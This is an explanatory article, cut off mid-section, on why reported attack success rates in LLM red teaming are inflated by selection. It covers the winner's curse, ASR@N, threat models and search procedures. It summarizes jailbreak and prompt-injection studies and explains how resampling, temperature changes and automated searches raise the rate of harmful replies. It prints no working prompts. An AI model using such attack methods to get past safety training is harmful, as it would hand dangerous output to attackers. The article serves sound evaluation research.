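# Correcting inflated attack success rates in AI red teaming

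## Why the best attack found looks better than it is

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. It began in military war-gaming, where a "red" team had to think like the enemy, and then spread to cybersecurity, where such teams simulate break-ins. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, trace its spread from there to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. An LLM red team writes prompts that might draw out what the developer trained the model to withhold, such as help with a crime.

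Sometimes a red team wants only a single bad output, which proves without statistics that the failure is possible. But teams increasingly publish success rates, and people use them to argue that one model is safer or one attack stronger than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence for such claims is often poor. When a team searches through many attacks and reports the success rate of the best one, that rate is usually too high, even if the team judged every output correctly and hid nothing.

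The *target model* is the language model under attack. A *goal* is one harmful request that the attack is meant to make the target model fulfil. Red teamers usually go beyond the plain wording of the request and try many prompts, or many configurations of an attack. Each of these is a *candidate*. Each time they send a candidate, the target model returns one output, called a *draw*. A *judge* then labels the draw a success or a failure. The judge can be a person, a simple rule (such as checking the reply for a stock refusal phrase) or another language model, and all of them make mistakes.

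In practice, the *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of goals, rather than attacks, that count as successes, as Chouldechova and colleagues observe. Papers differ on what it takes for a goal to count. Some take one draw per goal and require it to succeed, while others accept a success on any of N attempts, a measure known as ASR@N. Both measures depend on the *per-attempt success probability*, the chance that one fresh draw from a given candidate succeeds. A team can't observe this probability directly and can only estimate it by sending the candidate some number of times and counting the successes.

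### Why the same prompt gets different answers

An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each pick changes the probabilities for the next, so an unlikely token near the start of a reply can be enough to turn a refusal into an answer. A setting called temperature controls how random these picks are. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt should always get the same reply. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that replies from commercial services still vary at this setting. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company attributes this mainly to changing server load, which alters how many requests the hardware processes together.

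Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this variation flips a safety decision. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 replies. When only the seed changed, 12% to 24% did at temperature 1 and 5% to 12% at temperature zero, though Larsen traces some of the flips at zero to the judge. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger ones, but the problem seems to. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, cite earlier work in which frontier models also complied with an unchanged prompt once researchers had sent it enough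 times.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give a starker example in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They put 50 harmful requests in plain words to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, and none of their three judging methods found a single success. Then they sent each request 100 times, unchanged, at the default temperature of a common program for running models. This time a judge model counted 25 of the 50 requests as successes. Some of those may be false positives, since the judge had 100 chances per request to make a mistake. Still, a refusal on the first try was weak evidence that the model would keep refusing over 100 tries.

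Chouldechova and colleagues estimated the underlying probabilities by collecting 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests, under each of 49 sampling configurations, from two sizes of Llama 2. The average chance of success on one draw stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual requests changed a good deal. As the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically zero to slightly above it. Each candidate has a probability of working, and five or ten draws give only a rough estimate of it, so it is a mistake to sort candidates into those that work and those that don't.

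### Two hundred equal attacks

Suppose a red team has 200 candidate attacks for one goal and, unknown to the team, each has a 10% chance of succeeding on each draw. The team tries every candidate five times, calculates its *search score* (the success rate on those five draws), and keeps the candidate with the highest score, the *winner*. How high will the winner's search score be?

A single candidate with a 0.1 chance of success on each draw averages 0.5 successes in five draws, so it usually scores 0 or 1, but it can score 3. The probability that it succeeds on the first three draws and fails on the last two is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.00081. There are ten equally likely ways to get three successes in five draws, so the probability of exactly three successes is 0.0081.

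The binomial distribution is this reasoning in general form. It applies when the draws are independent and each has the same success probability p. The chance of exactly x successes in n draws is then

P(x) = (number of ways to choose x draws out of n) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x).

With n = 5 and p = 0.1 it gives the following:

| Successes in 5 draws | Search score | Probability for one candidate | Expected number among 200 |
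|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59.0% | 118 |
| 1 | 20% | 32.8% | 66 |
| 2 | 40% | 7.3% | 15 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.81% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.045% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.001% | 0.002 |

The last three rows add up to 0.00856, so a team with only one candidate would see a score of 3 or more out of 5 less than 1% of the time. But this team has 200 candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. The chance that a given candidate scores below 3 is 0.99144, and the chance that all 200 do is 0.99144 to the power of 200, or about 0.18. So with probability about 82%, the winner scores at least 3 out of 5 and appears to work at least 60% of the time, even though its true rate is 10%.

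If the team could repeat the whole search many times, the winner's score would average about 58%. Five fresh draws from the same winner would average 10%, and 59% of the time they would contain no success. About 118 candidates have the opposite error and score zero. The team would presumably discard them as failures, although each is exactly as good as the winner. The scores of all 200 candidates average 10%, which is correct, so the overestimate comes from reporting only the top score.

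Real candidates differ in strength, and a search tends to find the better ones, which makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. Suppose ten of the 200 candidates succeed on half of their draws and the other 190 on 10%. The winner is now nearly always one of the ten strong candidates, but its score averages about 83%, while its true rate averages a little under 50%. The winner is both stronger and luckier than most candidates, and its score doesn't show how much is due to each.

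### The winner's curse and regression to the mean

The *winner's curse* is the tendency of a selected winner's score to exceed its true value. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*, the term first appeared in a 1971 paper on bidding for drilling leases, written by Capen, Clapp and Campbell of the oil company Atlantic Richfield.

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains the logic with an auction. Several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates of its value are right on average but vary widely. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the tract tends to go to a company that overestimated it, even if no expert was biased. In the worse version of the curse, the winner pays more than the tract is worth. In the milder version, the tract is only worth less than the winner's experts estimated. The milder version carries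 over to red teaming, where the best attack found may be real but weaker than its score suggests. The problem gets worse with more competitors. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a bidder who wins against 50 others should feel "ill", and the winning attack in the example above beat 199 others.

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. The idea comes from the study of heredity. In 1886, Galton reported in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* that, on average, adult children deviate from average height only two-thirds as much as their parents do.

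Regression to the mean does not require heredity. Senn (2011), *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, simulates the blood pressure of 1,000 people on two occasions, with no treatment in between. The group as a whole does not change. But among the 285 people whose first reading was high, the ones a clinic would select, the average falls by more than 2 mmHg at the second reading. Selecting on the first reading keeps people who happened to be above their usual level that time, and leaves out those who were normal the first time and high the second.

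Senn warns that if people apply a treatment with no effect to the road junctions with the worst accident records, it will seem to work when they compare accidents before and after. The same problem arises in red teaming. If a developer collects the attacks with the highest search scores, changes the model, and finds that those attacks succeed less often, some of that fall would have happened without the change.

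### When the bias arises

The bias needs two things at once:

1. The scores are noisy, so that a candidate's score can differ from its true success probability by chance.
2. The team selects on the same scores that it reports.

The amount of inflation depends heavily on how noisy the scores are. With no noise, the highest score would be correct and would belong to the best candidate. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the winner's curse on public leaderboards, which rank language models by benchmark score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the top score among 173 models was 79.2%, of which an estimated 0.9 percentage points came from selection. The average inflation for the 200 equal candidates is 48 points. Much of this difference arises because each model is scored on 500 tasks and each candidate on only five draws, though the cases differ in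 other ways too, since the models on a leaderboard are not all equally able.

As for the second condition, a team can choose its winner on one batch of draws and report the success rate on another. The winner may still have been chosen by luck, but that luck does not carry over into the new draws. Research on jailbreaks (attacks that get round a model's safety training) has often skipped this step. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the search accepts a prompt as soon as the judge returns one harmful verdict. A prompt that succeeds once in twenty draws can be accepted this way, and if the team then counts the same verdict as its result, it records the prompt as a success.

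Ordinary sampling error, unlike selection bias, does not inflate the success rate on average. If a team fixes 150 prompts in advance, plans one draw for each, and finds that 75 succeed, it reports a success rate of 50%. Beyer and colleagues calculate that the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on new prompts of the same kind runs from about 42% to 58%. The error is as likely to be downward as upward, and it would average out over many repetitions. There is no selection bias because the team reports the result for the whole set. The bias returns if the team runs five attack methods on the same 150 prompts and headlines the best, or if it presents the 75 prompts that succeeded as 75 working attacks, since the 100% success rate of each is based on a single draw.

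Putting an ordinary confidence interval around the winner's score doesn't help either. Xu and colleagues point out that on leaderboards, each model's score is unbiased on its own, but sorting the scores adds an effect that no single model's standard error can capture. In the example of the 200 equal candidates, a winner with 3 successes out of 5 gets a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 95%, which is wide but still excludes the true rate of 10%. The interval starts even higher for winners with 4 or 5 successes. As a result, an interval that should miss the true rate at most one time in 20 misses it in about 82% of such searches.

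## Choosing which success rate to estimate

In the example of the 200 equal candidates, the winning prompt's three successes in five draws are a correct record of those draws. The team makes a mistake only when it uses the 60% to estimate how often that prompt will work in future. So a team can't tell whether a success rate needs correcting until it has chosen a *target quantity*, the exact rate or probability that the reported number stands for. Statisticians call this an estimand. Red-team reports mainly use four target quantities, and choosing attacks by their results biases the estimates of some but not others.

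### Four target quantities

The most modest claim is that the target model has produced a certain harmful output at least once, which shows that the failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and mostly exempt it from their criticism, because nobody is measuring a rate. Selection can't bias this claim, because if one draw in ten thousand contained working instructions, the model produced them, however many other draws the team threw away.

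The judging can still go wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated each plain request 100 times, a judge model counted half of the requests as successes, a check for stock refusal phrases counted all of them, and an informal reading by hand counted about 42%. An existence claim is safest when a person has read the output in question. A search that finds no successes doesn't show that the failure can't happen, because a prompt that succeeds once in 200 draws on average will produce no successes in 100 draws 61% of the time.

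The per-attempt success probability of a particular prompt is the chance that it will work if somebody sends it again. This matters to anyone who plans to reuse the prompt, such as an attacker who copies it from a forum or a developer who keeps it to test each new version of the model. The score that the winning prompt received during the search overstates this probability.

ASR@N describes a whole attack procedure rather than a prompt. The team takes a set of goals, gives the procedure N attempts at each, and counts the goals on which at least one attempt succeeds. With G goals, and with y(i, j) equal to 1 if attempt j on goal i succeeds and 0 if it fails,

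ASR@N = (1/G) × the sum over all goals i of max[y(i, 1), …, y(i, N)].

ASR@N counts a goal as reached if any of N attempts at it works. ASR@1 is the ordinary single-attempt rate. For larger N, it is the share of these goals an attacker would reach by making up to N attempts at each. Keeping the best attempt is part of the definition, so it introduces no bias, provided that N counts every attempt. If a team makes 500 attempts per goal, picks out the ten most promising replies and reports an ASR@10, the number is really an ASR@500. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, recommends choosing N before the test, not after seeing which N gives a favorable result.

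Evaluators also need to state what counts as an attempt. It can be another response sampled from the same prompt, a response to a new prompt, or one step of a search that adapts to earlier replies. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that the success rate rises differently with the number of attempts, N, in each case. This is because the attempts depend on one another to different degrees. For example, ten near-copies of a prompt may be more likely to all fail than ten unrelated prompts.

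The remaining quantity to estimate is the procedure's success rate on new goals. A test set holds perhaps 50 or 200 harmful requests, and attackers won't confine themselves to those. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction for ordinary benchmarks, between a model's accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions and its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. An estimate for the larger population needs a wider confidence interval because the choice of questions adds error. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the larger population.

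Whether selection biases the estimated success rate on new goals depends on what the team selected. If the procedure starts a fresh search for every goal and nobody adjusted it to suit the test goals, its ASR@N on those goals is a fair estimate of its ASR@N on other goals of the same kind. But suppose the team chose the best of 40 prompt templates by trying each once on the same 50 goals, and every template works half the time on any goal. The best template would score about 65% on average on those goals, but only about 50% on 50 new ones. This is the same winner's curse that occurs with repeated draws, except that here it occurs across goals.

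Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, show how far apart such numbers can be. They ran one attack in 36 configurations against 100 goals, with one draw per combination. On the open model Mistral-7B, the average configuration succeeded on 16% of the goals and the best on 81%. For every goal, at least one configuration succeeded, giving a combined rate of 100%. As an ASR@36, the 100% needs no correction. The 81% is a search score when used to predict results on new goals, but it is probably only a little too high, since it rests on 100 goals and most of the other configurations scored far lower. Maple and colleagues interpret the gap between 81% and 100% as a sign that different configurations succeed on different goals. They may be right, but the combined rate also benefits from 36 draws per goal, and they did not test the best configuration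 with that many draws.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues approach attack success rates as a medical statistician would approach survival rates. In a hypothetical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% of those on the old one are alive after three years. A doctor who calls the new treatment better is making a claim about future patients, and the two percentages are only evidence for it. If one percentage measured survival after two years and the other after three, the comparison would be worthless however many patients took part. Medical researchers would hardly make that mistake, but its equivalent is common in the jailbreak literature.

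To prevent it, they propose that every study write down a *probabilistic threat model* with three parts:

1. The success criterion, which defines exactly what kind of reply counts as harmful. An ideal expert would apply it without error, and the actual judge is an imperfect stand-in for that expert.
2. The goal distribution, meaning the population of harmful requests that the study is about. The test set is a sample from it.
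3. The conditions, such as what access the attacker has, what resources, and whether the attacker develops the attack on the target model itself or on some other model.

Researchers must also specify how they turn the results of single draws into a result for each goal, for instance by using one draw or by counting the goal as achieved if any of N draws succeeds. Without this rule, the ASR has no definite target quantity. Two ASRs are comparable if it would make sense to compare their target quantities even with perfect data, a condition called conceptual coherence, and if each ASR is a valid measurement of its own target quantity.

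The conditions matter when a study compares models. If a team searches for attacks on model A, keeps the successful ones and then tries them on model B, it has selected the attacks using A's sampled responses but not B's. Some of A's apparent weakness is then due to luck, and some is real but arises because the attacks were fitted to A.

An ASR can lack validity because of the requests chosen for the test. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly forbidden requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 attack methods on eight models. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, which is not a harmful question. They judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high ASR on such requests is little evidence about a model's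 safety. Validity also fails when a judge makes more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's, since this can make two equally safe models look unequal.

### A best-of-392 rate against a one-draw rate

Their main example of an incoherent comparison comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies decoding settings such as temperature. Huang and colleagues compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an established attack that optimizes a string of text added to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective. The model is now old, and we can't infer anything about current systems from either figure, but the way the figures were produced is still instructive.

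For GCG, the team ran 500 optimization steps on each goal and drew one reply to the final prompt. For Generation Exploitation, they drew eight replies under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply, and the judge labeled that one. So GCG's 0.31 is a one-draw success rate, while Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is approximately an ASR@392.

The difference in attempts could account for much of the gap in reported success rates. If a single draw succeeds only 1% of the time on some goal, the chance that all 392 draws fail is 0.99 to the power of 392, or about 0.02, so the goal has a 98% chance of counting as a success. The published numbers therefore don't show whether either attack is better or the two are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would also give GCG 392 chances by drawing one reply from each of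 392 of the 500 prompts it passed through during its search.

Huang and colleagues had changed the decoding settings and increased the number of draws in the same experiment, so their results couldn't show how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 draws per goal under each setting. On the 13B model, the average success rate of a single draw hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the share of goals with at least one success in 49 draws rose as the settings became more random.

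ASR@49 can rise while ASR@1 stays the same, because ASR@49 also depends on how the chances of success are spread across goals. Imagine 100 goals with an average success probability of 20%, so that ASR@1 is 20%. If 20 of the goals always succeed and the other 80 never do, ASR@49 is also 20%. If each goal instead has a 20% chance of success on every draw, ASR@49 is practically 100%. A higher temperature moved Llama 2 some of the way from the first pattern toward the second, creating small chances of success that add up over 49 draws. The paper's conclusion is that random settings raised the ASR only in combination with many repeated draws. That conclusion fits the 13B model better than the 7B one, whose single-draw rate rose noticeably with temperature.

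An elaborate attack that gets many attempts should beat simply repeating the unmodified request. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 attacks about 50 attempts per goal, but tried each unmodified request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, those single attempts succeeded on 31% of the 160 requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests to the same model 50 times each, with no attack and at temperature 2.0, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, the best attack scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored less than 60%.

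There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the 83%. The judge was different from Chu's, so the comparison with 88% is rough. A temperature of 2.0 is twice the highest value that Huang and colleagues had tried, and not every attacker can set it. Replies at that temperature can also be garbled, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that automatic judges may pass incoherent text as a success. But whatever the exact figure, a paper that reports the best of K attempts for a new attack should show that the attack does better than repeating the request unchanged K times, and a baseline of one draw cannot show that.

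### Attackers keep their lucky draws too

One objection to correcting for luck is that it makes the model look safer than it is. A real attacker resends a request until he gets the reply he wants, and on this view a red team that keeps its lucky draws is doing the same. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) come close to this position in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They argue that because attackers can automate thousands of attempts, ASR@N at large N measures practical risk more faithfully than ASR@1.

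A properly labeled ASR@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, should not be marked down because the attacker got lucky. Suppose a prompt works on 30% of draws. The chance that ten independent draws all fail is 0.7 to the power of 10, or just under 3%, so an attacker who sends the prompt ten times has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Both rates are correct, since the 30% is for one message and the 97% is for ten.

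Developers have begun to publish success rates for both single and repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports prompt injection figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. In one test, where the model operated a graphical interface with no extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. The formula for a single prompt can't convert the first figure into the second. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would already have reached 98% within 20 attempts. Evidently some cases were much harder than others, or failures tended to cluster, so readers given only one of the two figures couldn't work out the other.

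Even where the objection holds, it doesn't justify every choice of N. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that commercial services limit how fast a customer can send requests, and may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful ones. ASR@10,000 against such a service applies only to an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts despite those defenses. Someone who has downloaded an open model faces no such limits. The attacker also has to recognize a success. Given 392 replies to a request for dangerous instructions, a novice may not know which would work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the ASR fell only modestly when the separate scoring model, rather than the judge, chose the best reply. But Huang and colleagues had trained both models in the same way on similar data, so the result is weak evidence about a human attacker with poor judgment.

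The objection fails once the claim is about a reusable prompt. The winner among the 200 equal candidates still works only 10% of the time, even for the attacker who found it. He did get harmful replies during the search, and an ASR@N for the search rightly counts them. But if he sells the prompt as one that works 60% of the time, he is overstating its success rate. The error matters most to buyers who have only one chance, for example because a failed attempt would raise an alarm.

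It fails again when someone compares rates from searches of different sizes. He and colleagues re-ran 11 published attacks, giving each the same cap on replies from the target model, and tracked how the ASR changed as they raised the cap. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 goals, they compared TAP, in which a second language model refines the prompts, with Best-of-N, which sends random variations of the request. TAP led 60.5% to 43.5% with five draws per goal, but Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5% with 100. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where an attack that was weaker on one attempt had overtaken its rival by the fifteenth. A paper that gave TAP five draws and Best-of-N 100 would report a gap of more than 35 points, mostly because of the difference in draws.

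Nguyen and colleagues saw an even larger reversal on the open model Vicuna. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a fixed fictional template by 64% to 32% when it could draw up to 25 replies per goal and the template only one. When each could draw at most five replies, the template won by 66% to 16%. Neither ranking is the true one. The rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one between the two comparisons, and the researchers ran each version only once on 50 goals.

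Attacks compared at equal N can still require different amounts of effort. In tests by He and colleagues, an attack called ReNeLLM achieved 98.7% of the goals across five models with an average of only about four draws per goal from the target model, but it relied heavily on a second model to prepare each prompt. Whether ReNeLLM is the most efficient attack depends on whether the attacker is limited more by access to the target model or by computing power. Evaluators have to specify this in the threat model, because no formula can determine it.

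The table matches common claims to the quantity that each one needs.

| Claim | Target quantity | Does selecting on the same draws bias it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model can produce this output" | Whether the harmful output has ever occurred | No, if the judge was right about that output |
| "This prompt works x% of the time" | Per-attempt success probability of that prompt | Yes, upward |
| "With N attempts per goal, this attack reaches x% of the tested goals" | ASR@N of the whole procedure | No, if N counts every attempt and the team fixed it beforehand |
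| "This attack reaches x% of harmful requests of this kind" | The procedure's ASR@N on new goals | Yes, upward, if the team chose or tuned the procedure on the tested goals; otherwise no |
| "Attack A is stronger than attack B" | ASR@N of both, with the same N, goals and success criterion | Not at equal N, if the team tuned neither attack on the tested goals; at unequal N the rates aren't comparable |
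| "Model A is safer than model B" | ASR@N of the same procedure on both models | Yes, if the team kept attacks because they worked on one of the two |

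## How searching and stopping push the score up

When candidates differ in strength, only part of the winner's lead over the average is luck, and anyone who plans to reuse the winning prompt needs to know how large that part is. It depends on how many candidates the team tried, how many draws each one got, how much the candidates truly differ, and how the search runs. Most searches build new candidates from old ones or give extra draws to promising ones, rather than testing a fixed list once, and many stop as soon as something works.

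### Two hundred unequal attacks

A red team again has 200 candidates for one goal, sends each one five times, and keeps the top scorer, breaking ties at random. This time the true success rate varies across candidates, following a Beta(1,9) distribution. Beta distributions cover values between 0 and 1, and their two parameters set the mean and the spread. For Beta(1,9) the mean is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and the share of candidates whose true rate exceeds p is (1 − p)^9. So 39% of the candidates work more than 10% of the time, 4% more than 30% of the time, and only one in 500 more than half the time. This mix of many weak attacks and a few decent ones seems a reasonable model of a search, but the exact shape is an assumption, chosen partly to keep the arithmetic simple.

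If a candidate's true rate p were known, the binomial formula would give its chance of x successes in five draws. Since p is unknown, that chance has to be averaged over all values of p, each weighted by how common it is. The weight for Beta(1,9) is 9(1 − p)^8, so

P(x) = (number of ways to choose x draws out of 5) × 9 × ∫ p^x (1 − p)^(13 − x) dp,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and equals x! (13 − x)! / 14!. Statisticians call the result the beta-binomial distribution. For four successes it gives 5 × 9 × 4! × 9! / 14! = 45/10,010, or about 0.45%.

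| Successes in 5 draws | Probability for one candidate | Expected number among 200 | Chance that this is the winning score | Average true rate of candidates with this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3% | 129 | practically 0 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 24.7% | 49 | practically 0 | 13.3% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 16 | 0.4% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 4.5 | 36.4% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.9 | 53.8% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 40.0% |

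The chance of each winning score follows from the probabilities for one candidate. The winning score is 4 out of 5 if all 200 candidates score 4 or less but not all score 3 or less. One candidate scores 4 or less with probability 0.9995 and 3 or less with probability 0.9950. Raising both to the power of 200 gives 0.905 and 0.367. The difference, 0.54, is the probability that the winning score is 4, which makes 4 the most likely winning score. Weighting each possible winning score by its chance gives an average of about 74%.

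Among candidates that score 4 out of 5, the average true rate equals the chance that a sixth draw would succeed. The sixth success adds a factor of p to the integral, which changes it from 4! × 9! / 14! to 5! × 9! / 15!. The ratio is 5/15, so these candidates work a third of the time on average. In general, candidates with x successes have an average true rate of (x + 1)/15, known as the posterior mean. Averaging this over the possible winning scores gives an average true rate of about 31% for the winner.

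A candidate picked at random would work 10% of the time, and the winner works 31% of the time on average, so the search does help. But the winner's score is 74%, so of its 64-point lead over the average candidate, 21 points are real improvement and 43 are luck. The winner usually isn't the strongest of the 200 candidates, which has a true rate of about 47% on average, because five draws are too few to identify it reliably.

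### Candidates, draws and spread

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula that shows what drives the bias. They study language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test, which is statistically much the same as a search for attacks. They assume that both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions. In simplified form, the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value is then

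κ × e² / √(s² + e²).

Here s is the standard deviation of the true rates, and e is the standard deviation of the noise in one candidate's score. K is the number of candidates, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ grows slowly with K, from 1.5 for 10 candidates to 2.7 for 200 and 3.2 for 1,000.

The formula shows the direction of each effect better than its size. For the 200 candidates it gives 29 points instead of the correct 43, because scores based on five draws have a much longer upper tail than a normal distribution. Another of Hu and Tang's results, which fits the example exactly, is that the real share of the winner's lead over the average is s² / (s² + e²), or one third in the example. Animal breeders use this ratio to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will reappear in its offspring.

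Exact calculations with the beta-binomial distribution give the following averages. The true rates in every row have a mean of 10%.

| Candidates | Draws each | Spread of true rates | Winner's score | Winner's true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Beta(1,9) | 39% | 20% |
| 200 | 5 | Beta(1,9) | 74% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 5 | Beta(1,9) | 88% | 36% |
| 200 | 1 | Beta(1,9) | 100% | 18% |
| 200 | 20 | Beta(1,9) | 56% | 41% |
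| 200 | 100 | Beta(1,9) | 49% | 46% |
| 50 | 20 | Beta(1,9) | 45% | 33% |
| 200 | 5 | none (all 10%) | 58% | 10% |
| 200 | 5 | Beta(0.2,1.8) | 97% | 72% |

Trying more candidates helps find a better one, but the winner's score rises faster than its true rate. With five draws each, no candidate can score above 5 out of 5, and candidates with that score have an average true rate of 40%. Even with 10,000 candidates, the winner's true rate would average no more than 40%.

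Extra draws per candidate lower the winner's score and raise its true rate, so a team that switches from five draws to 20 will report a lower score for an attack that works better. Testing 50 candidates 20 times each takes the same 1,000 draws as testing 200 candidates five times each, and it finds a slightly better winner (a true rate of 33% against 31%) whose score is far closer to its true rate. The best split depends on how widely true rates vary, which a team rarely knows in advance, but trying as many prompts as possible a few times each is not obviously a good use of a fixed number of draws.

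Luck inflates the top score less when the candidates' true success rates vary widely. Under Beta(0.2,1.8), nearly half the candidates work less than 1% of the time and about ten of the 200 work more than half the time, so a high score usually belongs to an attack that really is strong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report that in business decisions, too, the expected disappointment with the chosen option shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. A target model that resists nearly every attack about equally well gives a narrow spread of true rates, so the inflation, relative to the true rate, is likely to be worst on models that are hard to break.

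### When the search keeps an old score

Many automated searches work in rounds. They keep the best prompt so far, called the incumbent, and replace it when a new candidate scores higher. Some searches retest the incumbent at every comparison, while others store the score it got when it was selected and never retest it.

If a search stores its highest score so far, that score can only rise. Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, simulated such a search with normally distributed noise as large as the spread of true quality. The stored score exceeded the incumbent's true quality by 2.0 standard deviations after 32 evaluations, 2.9 after 512 and 3.6 after 8,192. With a third as much noise, the gap grew more slowly and was just under 1 standard deviation after 8,192 evaluations. So a long search usually adds to an early overestimate in its record and does not correct it.

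An overrated incumbent can also keep out better prompts. Take an incumbent that really works 20% of the time but once scored 4 out of 5, and a challenger that works 40% of the time. To beat the stored score, the challenger has to succeed on all five draws, which happens 1% of the time. If the team gives both prompts five fresh draws, the challenger wins 64% of the time. In *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024), a theoretical paper on evolutionary algorithms, the algorithms re-score the incumbent in every round because the search might otherwise stay stuck for a long time. Hu and Tang, who call the effect lock-in, found patterns consistent with it in their own loops but did not isolate it as the cause.

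The evidence is mixed on whether a search should always re-score its incumbent. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, analyzed a simple algorithm that repeatedly changes a single string of bits, trying to fill it with ones from the left. They proved that if the algorithm keeps the old score, it still finds the solution efficiently when noise disturbs a constant share of the evaluations. An earlier analysis had shown that with re-scoring, the algorithm tolerates only a noise rate that shrinks almost as fast as the square of the string's length grows. With re-scoring, a good incumbent risks an unluckily low score in every round. Keeping the old score avoids this, and an overrated incumbent is eventually replaced by a string that really is as good as the inflated score.

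Their algorithm accepts ties, and its noise differs from that of five random draws, so the proof doesn't directly apply to red teaming. But Li's simulation also favored stored scores. When noise was as large as the spread of true quality, the search with stored scores had reached a true quality 3.5 standard deviations above average after 8,192 evaluations, compared with only 1.1 for the search that re-scored. In an exploratory run with a real language model, stored scores gave no such advantage within 400 evaluations. A team may therefore have good reason to let its search keep old scores, but it can't report them as success rates.

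### Children of lucky parents

Searches often produce new candidates by rewriting the current winner. A rewrite can keep whatever makes the winner's wording effective, but not the luck in the winner's score. Suppose a winner scored 4 out of 5 and has a true success rate of one third, the average for such candidates in the Beta(1,9) example. The team makes 200 rewrites, each with the same true rate, and tests each one five times. The best rewrite will score 5 out of 5 with probability 56%, and almost certainly 4 out of 5 otherwise. The top score in the search log therefore rises from 80% to an average of 91%, although every prompt works only a third of the time.

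The search can even accept a rewrite that lowers the true success rate and record it as an improvement. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes the true score worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. In red teaming, this could be a rewrite that lowers the success rate by 10 points when the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. About 16% of the time, noise makes this rewrite look better and the search accepts it. In those cases, the measured success rate rises by about 5 points on average. This matters most once a search has used up the easy improvements. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a crude instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the model and the task.

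### When promising candidates get more draws

Some searches decide after each result which prompt to try next, so that they send promising prompts more often than hopeless ones. Statisticians study such rules under the name multi-armed bandits, after a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a bandit rule to choose between styles of attack.

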